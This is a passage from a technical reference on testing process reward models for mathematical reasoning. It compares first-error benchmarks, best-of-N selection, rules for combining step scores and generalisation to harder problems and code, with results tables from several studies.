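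A judge's score also depends on the form of the question, so testing with a single prompt can underestimate the judge. When the models were told to give a verdict on every step instead of the number of the first wrong one, GPT-5's first-error F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

Other tests apply the same idea to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) measures how often a judge and human annotators mark the same action as the first error. On Agent Error Bench, a similar test, the larger GPRM found the first error in 54% of cases, although it was trained only on mathematics. A system built on GPT-4.1 found it in 45%, and GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt found it in 28%. GPT-4.1 is a weak judge by current standards, with a first-error F1 of 21.3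 on Hard2Verify, so this result doesn't show that GPRM would beat a newer reasoning model.

### When a trained PRM is still worth having

The best prompted judges find errors more accurately than any PRM here, and they need no training. Whether a PRM is still worth using depends on how much training improves a model of a given size and how much compute the PRM takes to run. The table compares the same base models on ProcessBench before and after training. The results before training come from prompting each model to write out eight assessments and taking the majority vote.

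| Base model | Prompted judge | Trained PRM | Labels used for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 | 56.5 | People (PRM800K) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 | 73.5 | Continuations and a judge that agree |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 | 78.3 | Continuations and a judge that agree |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 52.2 | 48.4 | None |

Training on step labels raised scores by more than 30 points, partly because the specialised mathematics models were poor at judging solutions to begin with. The smaller one accepted every correct GSM8K solution but found only 15.5% of the errors in the flawed ones.

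The last row is the unsupervised PRM from Gadetsky and colleagues. In their test, it beat the same model used as a judge, but that judge only assigned probabilities and wrote nothing. When Zheng and colleagues let the same 14-billion-parameter model write one assessment per solution, it scored 50.5, slightly more than the PRM. The PRM's advantage here is that it scores almost as well without writing an assessment.

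The classifier's lower compute use matters most in search. In one beam-search test, Gan and colleagues kept four partial solutions and tried twelve continuations of each, so their PRM had to score 48 candidates at every step. A ten-step solution would require 480 scores, and a judge that generates 1,000 tokens per score would produce 480,000 tokens for one problem. A classifier would score the same candidates without generating any text. Reinforcement learning creates a similar load because it involves scoring thousands of solutions.

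GPRM loses much of this advantage because it writes an analysis of each step and requires the later steps as input. A search program therefore has to complete every candidate solution before GPRM can score the next step.

Finding the first error may also be a stricter test than some uses require. Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly, since their PRM scores below the best supervised PRMs on ProcessBench but is competitive with them for choosing solutions and for reinforcement learning.

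A strong reasoning model is the better choice when there are few solutions to check and a missed error would have serious consequences, especially when the solutions are proofs. Developers can also combine the two, for example by using a PRM to narrow 64 solutions to four and the reasoning model to check those four. This is riskier with proofs, because a PRM that often scores proofs wrongly may discard the only sound one.

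## Testing by choosing among candidate solutions

Developers also test PRMs by having them choose among several solutions to a problem, then checking the final answer of the chosen one. This test, called best-of-N, needs only problems with known answers, so it is far easier to set up than a benchmark with expert step labels. But a PRM can do well on it without judging the steps accurately.

### The procedure and its reference points

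A PRM scores each step, so choosing among N solutions to a problem requires a rule that combines each solution's step scores into one number. Comparisons between PRMs are fairest when they all choose from the same solutions, so *SCAN* (2025), which presents a way to clean up Monte Carlo labels, retests all its PRMs on one shared set.

The resulting accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of majority voting, which needs no reward model, and with pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions has the right answer. No method that picks one of the N solutions can exceed pass@N.

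Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem in seven problem sets. Majority voting averaged 66.2% accuracy across the sets. The upper limit was the pass@8 score of 74.7%, the average share of problems with at least one correct solution among the eight. Choosing solutions with the released seven-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) gave 67.6%, a gain of 1.4 points over voting out of a possible 8.5. The 72-billion-parameter version gave 69.3%.

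Some problem sets leave much less room for a PRM to improve on voting. On GSM8K, voting got 96.7% and the limit was 98.1%, so the set can hardly distinguish between good PRMs. On MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions with four answer options, the limit of 90.5% is misleadingly high because eight random guesses would include the right option 90% of the time.

A reward model can help most when right answers are rare. In one problem that Lightman and colleagues used, the task is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Their generator solved it about once in 1,000 attempts, so perhaps two of its 1,860 solutions were right. Majority voting has almost no chance of picking the correct answer, −√3, from such a pool, but the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

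### Weighted voting

Uesato and colleagues combined reward models with voting. For each final answer f, their program adds up the scores of all the solutions that end in f:

W(f) = Σ score(y), over all solutions y with final answer f

Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer, picks the answer with the largest total, and returns the highest-scoring solution with that answer. Suppose five solutions to the fraction problem include two that end in 14, with scores of 0.80 and 0.75, and three that end in 7, with scores of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.10. Majority voting picks 7, and so does best-of-5, because the solution scored 0.85 is overrated. Weighted voting picks 14, by 1.55 to 1.05.

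On GSM8K, weighted voting lowered the final-answer error rate by about one percentage point compared with choosing the highest-scoring solution. Lightman and colleagues tried it on MATH and saw no noticeable improvement. Weighted voting also requires a program that can check whether two answers are the same, so it can't be used for proofs.

Weighted voting is a poor test of the PRM itself. A PRM that gave every solution the same score would match majority voting, so even a useless model would get a respectable result.

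### Searching step by step

Developers also test PRMs in guided search, which uses the scores to choose which partial solutions the generator continues. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, sampled four possible next steps for each partial solution and searched for up to 20 steps.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) reports that beam search beat best-of-N on harder questions and with small compute budgets, but did worse on easier questions and with large budgets. Choosing the method by difficulty and budget nearly beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for instance with 16 generations instead of 64.

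Zhang and colleagues tested greedy search with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sampling eight candidates for each step. Search guided by their larger PRM averaged 66.6%. Using an ORM of the same size to choose among eight finished solutions averaged 66.5%, and majority voting averaged 62.5%. PRM-guided search and ORM selection generated similar amounts of text, so scoring every step gave no clear advantage in this test. The team suggests that value models may suit search better, because the step most likely to be correct is not always the one most likely to lead to the answer.

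Results from PRM-guided search are harder to interpret than best-of-N results. During search, each PRM steers the generator towards different solutions, so two PRMs don't choose from the same pool.

### Turning step scores into one number

The most common rules are to multiply the step scores, take the lowest or take the last. They can rank solutions differently even when every score is high. The table compares a four-step solution with every step scored 0.95 and a two-step solution with steps scored 0.92 and 0.94.

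| Rule | Four steps | Two steps | Solution chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.815 | 0.865 | Two steps |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.92 | Four steps |
| Last | 0.95 | 0.94 | Four steps |

Every step of the longer solution scores higher than every step of the shorter one, yet the shorter one has the higher product. This is reasonable if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, because four steps with a 5% chance of error each carry more total risk than two steps with chances of 8% and 6%. But the result also depends on where the generator breaks its lines. If it had written the longer solution as two long steps, and the PRM had scored each of these 0.95, the product would be 0.903 and the longer solution would be chosen.

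The last score is the natural choice for value scores, and also when each score is the probability that all the steps so far are correct. In the second case, the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count uncertainty about early steps several times. The last score should also be the lowest, because this probability cannot rise as the solution gets longer.

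Lightman and colleagues compared four ways of scoring solutions on 500 MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions per problem. They combined the step scores by taking either their product or their minimum, and counted neutral steps as either correct or wrong.

| | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral steps count as correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral steps count as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst variants differ by 0.8 points, or four problems. Even if the best variant solved every problem the worst one solved plus four more, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. The table also shows no consistent pattern, since the product is ahead in one row and behind in the other. These results give no reason to prefer any of the four variants, although Lightman and colleagues note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

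Two rules can have similar accuracy but choose different solutions. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects for length by taking the nth root of the product of n scores. A Qwen PRM chose among 32 solutions to each problem. The two rules picked different solutions for 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH problems. Both got 447 GSM8K problems right, and on MATH they got 372 and 369. In most disagreements, both chosen solutions had the right answer, so checking answers could not show which rule had picked the better reasoning.

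Zheng also tested what happens when a solution loses a step. Deleting the second step of the correct fraction solution leaves a gap in the argument, but if the remaining scores stay at 0.98, 0.96 and 0.95, the product rises from 0.867 to 0.894. The geometric mean falls slightly, from 0.965 to 0.963. Zheng put shortened solutions back into the pools and counted how often the choice changed. Across seven reward models and two problem sets, it changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 cases, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the Qwen PRM, the difference was only one or two points in the more careful version of the analysis, which could be due to chance.

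A PRM is also more likely to wrongly flag a correct solution if the solution is long. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, a correct solution with five steps gets through unflagged 90% of the time, but one with 30 steps only 55%. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. Under their assumptions about how errors vary and correlate between steps, a PRM's expected squared error, measured on a log scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. An ORM's error has an upper limit that doesn't depend on length.

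The evidence on which rule works best is mixed. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that using the last score worked poorly for PRMs trained on human labels and much better for those trained on Monte Carlo labels. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern, but their detailed results contain exceptions. The table gives average best-of-8 accuracy.

| PRM | Training labels | Product | Minimum | Last |
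| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 64.3% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 64.9% | 63.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.9% | 65.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and a judge that agree | 67.6% | 67.1% | 66.1% |

The first PRM did best with the last score, as expected, but the second did worst with it. When a larger generator produced the solutions, the last score no longer gave the first PRM an advantage.

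Other tests found small differences between sensible rules for combining step scores. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the product of the scores with the last score on three generators, and average accuracy differed by at most 1.0 point. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the highest step score did poorly because one good step is weak evidence about the others. The arithmetic mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopts the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

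Papers combine step scores in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Gan and colleagues use the last score for every PRM, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product for classifiers and the minimum for PRMs that output other kinds of scores. A developer can choose the rule on the development set, but should then use it unchanged on the test set.

### Process against outcome reward models

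Uesato and colleagues compared the two types of reward model on GSM8K. They generated 96 solutions to each problem and chose one by weighted voting. They checked the final answers automatically. For each system, they also had people check the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct final answers.

| Method | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
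| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

The ranges show how much the human raters disagreed. The lower figure counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error, and the higher one counts it if either did.

Both reward models were much better than voting, but they barely differed from each other. They were about nine problems out of 1,319 apart on final answers and about two solutions out of 200 apart on reasoning. The ORM's effect on reasoning is more surprising. All the solutions in the last column have right answers, so the ORM could only have reduced the flaws from 11.4% to 4.4% by responding to the steps.

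Lightman and colleagues' PRM beat both their ORM and majority voting on MATH for every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose to 1,860. The ORM was only slightly better than voting. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more solutions, while the PRM did not.

This large-scale test doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two models were trained on different solutions. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, which contains many convincing wrong answers, while the ORM was trained on a set about ten times larger, made up of 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. The ORM's labels were also misleading whenever a solution reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

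The team removed both complications in a smaller experiment, using models pretrained with about 200 times less computation. They sampled between one and 200 solutions per problem and trained three reward models on each set of solutions, with different labels:

- The large PRM labelled each step up to the first error.
- The large PRM gave the whole solution one label, "correct" only if it accepted every step.
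- A program labelled the solution by its final answer.

Each reward model chose among 500 solutions per problem. The model trained on step labels clearly did best at every training set size. The second model did noticeably better than the third, because the large PRM could reject right answers that rested on wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues consider the second model the fairer comparison, since such answers are less of a problem in some other fields. The model trained on step labels still outperformed it, so the advantage of step labels did not come only from rejecting right answers with wrong reasoning. The large PRM replaced human labellers throughout, so the experiment does not directly show the benefit of human labels.

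### Why the two studies differ

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of step supervision. In their small experiment, a reward model trained with step labels on few solutions did about as well as one trained with outcome labels on many. When both models had the same number of solutions, the one with step labels did better. The first comparison resembles the GSM8K study, where the PRM had step labels on 1,560 solutions and the ORM had outcome labels on more than 400 times as many.

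The explanation fits the data, but the GSM8K comparison also started its PRM from the ORM's weights, which would make their results more similar. The comparison therefore measured what a few step labels add to an ORM, not what they achieve alone.

Difficulty may matter as well. GSM8K problems are easier than MATH problems, and Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM already predicted step correctness well, which left less for step labels to improve. But Lightman and colleagues' PRM beat their ORM at every difficulty level within MATH, including the easiest. Neither group varied the amount of supervision on both problem sets, so how much each factor contributes remains uncertain.

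Later comparisons show a smaller advantage for PRMs. Lee and colleagues trained PRMs and ORMs from the same base models on PRM800K and had them choose among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Among classifiers, the PRM did better, and the smaller ORM did worse than majority voting. Among models that write out a check before scoring, the ORM did slightly better. Outside mathematics, the PRM's advantage disappeared.

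In best-of-8 tests, Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for an ORM of the same size. With a larger generator, the two were effectively tied, with the ORM at 70.8% and the PRM at 70.7%. With 64 solutions per problem, the ORM averaged 60.5% over six problem sets and the PRM 59.2%. But that average weights every set equally, including AIME24, a competition set with only 30 problems. The ORM solved four more of those than the PRM did. Without AIME24 and the similarly small AMC23, the PRM leads by two points on average over the other four sets.

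The same PRM and ORM have F1 scores of 78.3 and 38.9, respectively, for locating the first error, but this large difference barely shows in their best-of-N results.

A general-purpose language model can also choose among solutions. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview compare eight solutions in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons. It got 67.6%, the same as their smaller PRM. It got 65.3% when it instead marked each step as right or wrong and they chose the solution with the largest share of steps marked right.

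### Right answers that rest on flawed steps

Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is wrong. In ProcessBench, the reasoning is wrong in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems.

These solutions can lower an accurate PRM's test score. Suppose two solutions to the fraction problem both contain the wrong equation 5x = 6x − 7, but a second mistake changes one of the answers to 14. A PRM that judges the reasoning should rate both low, with no basis for choosing between them. A model that has learned to recognise plausible answers picks 14, which is marked correct.

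Zhang and colleagues found that their PRMs ranked in opposite orders on best-of-8 and on locating errors. In best-of-8, the PRM trained on their own Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9%, the one trained on a language model's judgements 65.3%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%.

The reversal in best-of-8 is weaker than it looks. About two-thirds of the one-point gap between the Monte Carlo and human labels comes from Minerva Math, where the two PRMs differ by 13 problems out of 272. The gap also depends on the scoring rule, since the PRM trained on human labels rises to 65.6% when solutions are scored by the minimum of their step scores instead of the product. All three PRMs also did worse than majority voting. The evidence is stronger that large differences in how well the PRMs locate errors produced almost no difference in best-of-8.

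The last column of the next table covers the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and at least one wrong step. It gives the share of these in which the PRM located the error, averaged over the four problem sets.

| PRM | Best-of-8 | Error located despite right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 64.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.9% | 38.2% |
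| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 58.1% |

The second and third PRMs perform about equally in best-of-8, but one detects about four times as many of these errors as the other. The averages for GSM8K are imprecise because that part contains only seven such solutions. The gap is just as clear on the harder sets.

Lee and colleagues used the same 521 solutions to argue the opposite. They called these "aha" solutions, in which the generator recovers from an earlier mistake, and counted a reward model as right if it accepted them. By this measure, PRMs did particularly badly, larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones, and ORMs did better than PRMs. The ORMs' performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions, so the ORMs weren't just recognising answers.

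A PRM that flags one of these solutions therefore passes Zhang and colleagues' test but fails Lee and colleagues'. Which result is right depends on the solution. The final argument may be sound if the generator corrects its mistake, but not if two mistakes cancel out. ProcessBench marks only the first error, so its labels can't distinguish these cases.

### From judging steps to judging answers

Choosing training methods by best-of-N results may produce PRMs that mostly score the final answer. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by finding the step where each PRM gave its lowest score. For four PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's, this was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much smaller for the team's own released PRMs. The final step usually contains the answer, and under the product or minimum rule the lowest score has the most influence on which solution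 is chosen.

A PRM that judges steps well can also give low final scores. A prefix that contains an error stays wrong, so scores should remain low to the end, and the PRM's confidence may grow with each step. The made-up scores for the fraction problem at the start of this reference represent such a PRM, and they are lowest on the last step in both solutions. A PRM trained to predict success should also be most confident once the answer appears. The 40% figure is therefore a reason to test whether these PRMs can locate errors, but it doesn't by itself prove that they ignore the reasoning.

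### When more candidates make the result worse

A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that the PRM might score above them. Suppose three-quarters of a generator's solutions are wrong, and each wrong one has a 1% chance of scoring higher than every correct one. The chance that at least one wrong solution does so is 6% in a pool of eight and 62% in a pool of 128.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats this as one case of a general problem, which is that the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Best-of-N and beam search both select candidates by highest score, so both have this problem. PRMs are especially prone to it because, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, they often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps.

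Accuracy can fall steeply as the number of candidate solutions grows. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* reports one set of results in which an ordinary PRM built on a one-billion-parameter model chose among solutions to GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 43.6% with eight solutions to 29.5% with 128. Testing only at N = 8 would have missed this drop, so developers should measure accuracy at several values of N, including the largest they plan to use.

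### Choosing between the tests

Many users only want the right answer, and best-of-N measures whether they get it. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend training with outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists. A PRM can also select well without being the best at finding errors. Gan and colleagues' PRM slightly beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in average best-of-N accuracy across six generators, although it scored almost eight points lower on ProcessBench.

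A developer with this purpose should run best-of-N with the generator, number of solutions and scoring rule that the finished system will use. The comparison should include majority voting, because a PRM that can't beat it adds computation without improving the answers. Zheng and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the generator, so a score with one generator may not apply to another.

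If a system can decline to answer, the size of the top score matters as well as the ranking. Uesato and colleagues had their system abstain when the chosen solution scored below a threshold. With the PRM, the final-answer error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7% when the system skipped the 30% of problems where that score was lowest, and to 1.5% when it skipped half.

First-error tests are better than best-of-N when someone will rely on the reasoning, as in teaching, proofs and AI oversight, because best-of-N counts a bad argument as a success if its final answer is right.

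Neither ProcessBench nor best-of-N is enough alone to test a system that selects solutions for people to read, because ProcessBench doesn't show which solutions the PRM would select and best-of-N doesn't show whether their reasoning is sound. The direct approach, used by Uesato and colleagues, is to let the PRM choose solutions, keep those with right answers, and have people check the steps in a random sample.

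## Testing on unseen problem sets

A PRM that finds errors in solutions to new competition problems may still fail on an Olympiad problem or a legal argument. Developers can run first-error and best-of-N tests on problems with varying similarity to the training data, and the meaning of the results depends on that similarity.

### Three distances from the training data

Suppose a developer trains a PRM on solutions to high-school competition problems, including the fraction problem. Another algebra problem from the same collection is close to the training data. An Olympiad problem is on the same subject but is harder. A question about whether a contract is binding is on a different subject.

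| Test problems | Example | What a good result shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New problems from the same collection | Train on PRM800K, test on MATH-500 | The PRM learned more than the answers to its training problems |
| Harder problems in the same subject | Train on MATH levels 1 to 3, test on levels 4 and 5 | Labels on problems that people can check easily also help on problems they can't |
| Other subjects | Train on mathematics, test on law | The PRM learned something about reasoning in general |

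A different collection can be an easier test. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose problems all come from MATH. Its first-error F1 is 62.6 on new MATH problems and 68.2 on GSM8K, which is absent from its labelled data but easier. Problems absent from the labelled data may also resemble ones in the base model's training data.

### Falling scores on harder problems

ProcessBench's four problem sets show how PRMs perform as problems get harder. The table gives first-error F1 on each set for Zhang and colleagues' four PRMs, which differ only in their training data.

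| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo (their own) | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judgements by a language model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels scores highest of the four on GSM8K, but its score is 54 points lower on Omni-MATH. Between the same two sets, the score of the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd drops by 55 points, while the scores of the other two drop by only 24 or 25.

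Part of the drop is common to nearly every model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the language model that supplied the judgements, falls from 76.2 to 52.2 when prompted as a judge, and even o1-mini falls from 93.2 to 82.4. A loss of about 24 points therefore seems normal for models of this generation, and PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels lose about 30 points more than that.

The comparison has one weakness as a test of unseen difficulty. The human-label PRM was trained on labelled solutions to MATH problems only, so the Olympiad sets were new to it, but Zhang and colleagues' data covers about 500,000 problems, some of which may be as hard as those in the Olympiad sets.

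### Why Monte Carlo labels do worse on hard problems

Zheng and colleagues propose two explanations for the extra loss. One is that language models often reach right answers through wrong steps on hard problems, so Monte Carlo labels mark many wrong steps as correct. A PRM trained on these labels should be too lenient. The other is that the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not suit steps from other generators.

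The accuracies behind the F1 scores allow a check of the first explanation.

| Source of labels | GSM8K, errors located | GSM8K, correct passed | Omni-MATH, errors located | Omni-MATH, correct passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 46.4% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Monte Carlo (their own) | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Judgements by a language model | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
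| People (PRM800K) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd fits the explanation, since it passes nearly everything on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on the team's own labels has the opposite fault and flags almost half of the correct solutions, including 59% of those on OlympiadBench.

The opposite labelling error probably explains this strictness. On very hard problems, all eight continuations often fail even after a correct step, so the step gets the label "wrong". A PRM trained on many such problems learns that steps in solutions to hard problems are usually wrong. Math-Shepherd takes its problems from GSM8K and MATH, so it contains fewer very hard ones, which may be why its PRM didn't become strict. Soft labels don't fix this error. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels passed 28.0% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions,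 and one trained on soft labels passed 29.2%.

Unfamiliar generators are a less likely cause. Qwen2.5-Math models generated the continuations for the team's own labels, and the same family generated 11% of the ProcessBench solutions for GSM8K and 26% of those for Omni-MATH. The share is higher for Omni-MATH because Zheng and colleagues left the weakest generators out of the harder sets. If unfamiliar generators were the main problem, the PRM should have done better on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K.

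The PRM passed a much smaller share of correct solutions on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, and the greater length of the Omni-MATH solutions explains little of the gap. The PRM passed 91.2% of the correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If it made independent mistakes at a constant rate, it would pass each correct step with a probability of 0.912^(1/5.1) = 0.982. Correct Omni-MATH solutions average 7.4 steps, so it would pass 0.982^7.4, or 87%, of them, but it passed only 54.4%.

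Errors in solutions that reach the right answer could matter more. Such solutions make up 34% of the flawed ones for Omni-MATH but only 3% for GSM8K. If the PRM missed all of these errors and located the others at the same rate on both sets, it would locate 42% of the errors on Omni-MATH, far more than the 12.1% it actually located.

Better automatic labels reduce the drop in score. Of two PRMs trained on the same solutions, the one trained on a language model's judgements lost less than half as many points as the one trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels. Lee and colleagues, who compute labels from the probabilities of right and wrong answers, report better first-error F1 than with Monte Carlo labels on both familiar and unfamiliar problem sets. They tuned the threshold separately for each set, so a threshold that was too strict for hard problems can't explain the difference.

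*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a process reward model (PRM) to detect errors written by a second model. The second model learns to write errors that the PRM misses, so the errors become harder as training continues. The method raised problem-solving accuracy over the strongest competing PRM by 3.4 points on average, and by 5.3 points on tasks unlike the training data. The larger gain on unfamiliar tasks suggests that a fixed training set contains too few kinds of error.

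### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

MATH rates each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5, which allows a more controlled test. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* treats levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The team fine-tuned generators on solutions to easy problems and trained reward models on the easy part of PRM800K. They used two sizes of Llemma, a language model for mathematics. They tested on MATH-500, which includes 262 hard problems, and used another 500 problems from all five levels as a development set.

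The researchers trained a process reward model (PRM), an outcome reward model (ORM) and a combined model that learned from both process and outcome labels. The table shows accuracy on the hard problems with 1,024 solutions per problem.

| Generator | Reward model | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | PRM, 7B | 19.2% | 22.8% | 15.7% |
| 7B | ORM, 7B | 19.2% | 21.2% | 16.3% |
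| 7B | Combined, 7B | 19.2% | 24.1% | 19.9% |
| 7B | Combined, 34B | 19.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| 34B | PRM, 34B | 26.4% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| 34B | ORM, 34B | 26.4% | 30.2% | 23.7% |
| 34B | Combined, 34B | 26.4% | 32.6% | 27.0% |

Weighted voting beat majority voting in every row, so reward models trained only on easy problems carry useful information about hard ones. Best-of-N clearly beat majority voting only when the large combined model scored solutions from the small generator. Best-of-N with the small PRM also trailed voting on easy problems (49.1% against 56.8%), so the poor best-of-N results aren't specific to hard problems.

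The paper concludes that reward models help more on harder problems. This is true of gains relative to the starting accuracy, but the gains in percentage points are about the same on easy and hard problems. With weighted voting, the small PRM added 3.4 points on easy problems and 3.6 on hard ones, while the small combined model added 6.4 and 4.9, respectively.

Step labels weren't essential either. The PRM did slightly better than the ORM at the smaller size and slightly worse at the larger one, by only a few problems each time. The ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the PRM's than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, as Uesato and colleagues also saw on GSM8K. In a related test on programming problems, the team trained only ORMs. A large ORM trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs and fully solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0%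 for a single attempt by the same generator.

These comparisons use only reward models trained on easy problems, so they don't measure how much worse a PRM does without labelled hard problems in its training data. The loss may be small, because level 4 problems aren't much harder than level 3 ones. A small generator fine-tuned on PRM800K solutions to easy problems got 36.0% on all of MATH-500 with majority voting over 256 solutions, and one fine-tuned on all levels got 36.2%. But with higher-quality training solutions, the large generator scored 3.2 points lower when trained only on easy problems.

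The team also used PRMs trained on easy problems as the reward in reinforcement learning. A PRM can reward attempts at hard problems without their answers. Training the small generator this way with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised its accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%. Rewarding it for correct final answers at all difficulty levels lowered its accuracy to 10.7%, even though this method used the answers to the hard problems.

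The result depends on the algorithm and the data. In a second experiment, PPO with a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels raised accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of about three problems. Iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO) also reached 16.0% when training used only easy problems, but accuracy fell to 10.7% when training included hard ones too. A PRM can therefore improve voting on hard problems without being a reliable reward for training on them.

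### Exam questions newer than the models

To rule out contamination, Lightman and colleagues took questions from exams released after they had compiled their pretraining data. Three were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the rest were the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. They used each reward model to select from 100 solutions to each question.

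| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives a total of 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234. The overall figures for the PRM and for voting are also consistent with 234, so 224 is probably a mistake.

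The PRM did best on every exam, but its advantage over voting came mainly from the problems most like its training data. It got about 27 more questions right than voting did, 17 of them on the AMC, whose problems resemble the competition problems in MATH. On the three AP exams together, it got 126 of 150 right and voting got 116.

The PRM's advantage over the ORM has the opposite pattern. The PRM got about 19 more AP questions right than the ORM, but only three or four more AMC problems. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. Training on outcomes seems to have produced rules for choosing competition solutions that didn't carry over to ordinary exam questions. The two models also trained on different sets of solutions, so the labels may not be the only cause of the gap.

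Lightman and colleagues describe this as a modest shift from the training data, which is fair. AP Chemistry and AP Physics are different subjects, but many of their questions mainly require setting up and solving an equation. The exams are also short, and in AP Calculus the PRM's lead over voting is three questions.

Uesato and colleagues also tested their GSM8K systems on pre-algebra problems from MATH and found no clear trend by type of supervision. But they measured whole systems, each with its own generator and way of choosing an answer. A system could do badly because its generator couldn't solve the new problems, even if its reward model judged solutions well. Lightman and colleagues' test isolates the reward models better, because they all chose among solutions from the same generator.

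### From mathematics to code

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a PRM trained on mathematics can select good programs. They trained two PRMs from Qwen2.5-72B, one on mathematics and one on code. Three generators produced solutions to four sets of programming problems, and the PRMs selected among them using best-of-N. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets, calculated from the paper's results.

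| Generator | One solution | Majority voting | PRM trained on mathematics | PRM trained on code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

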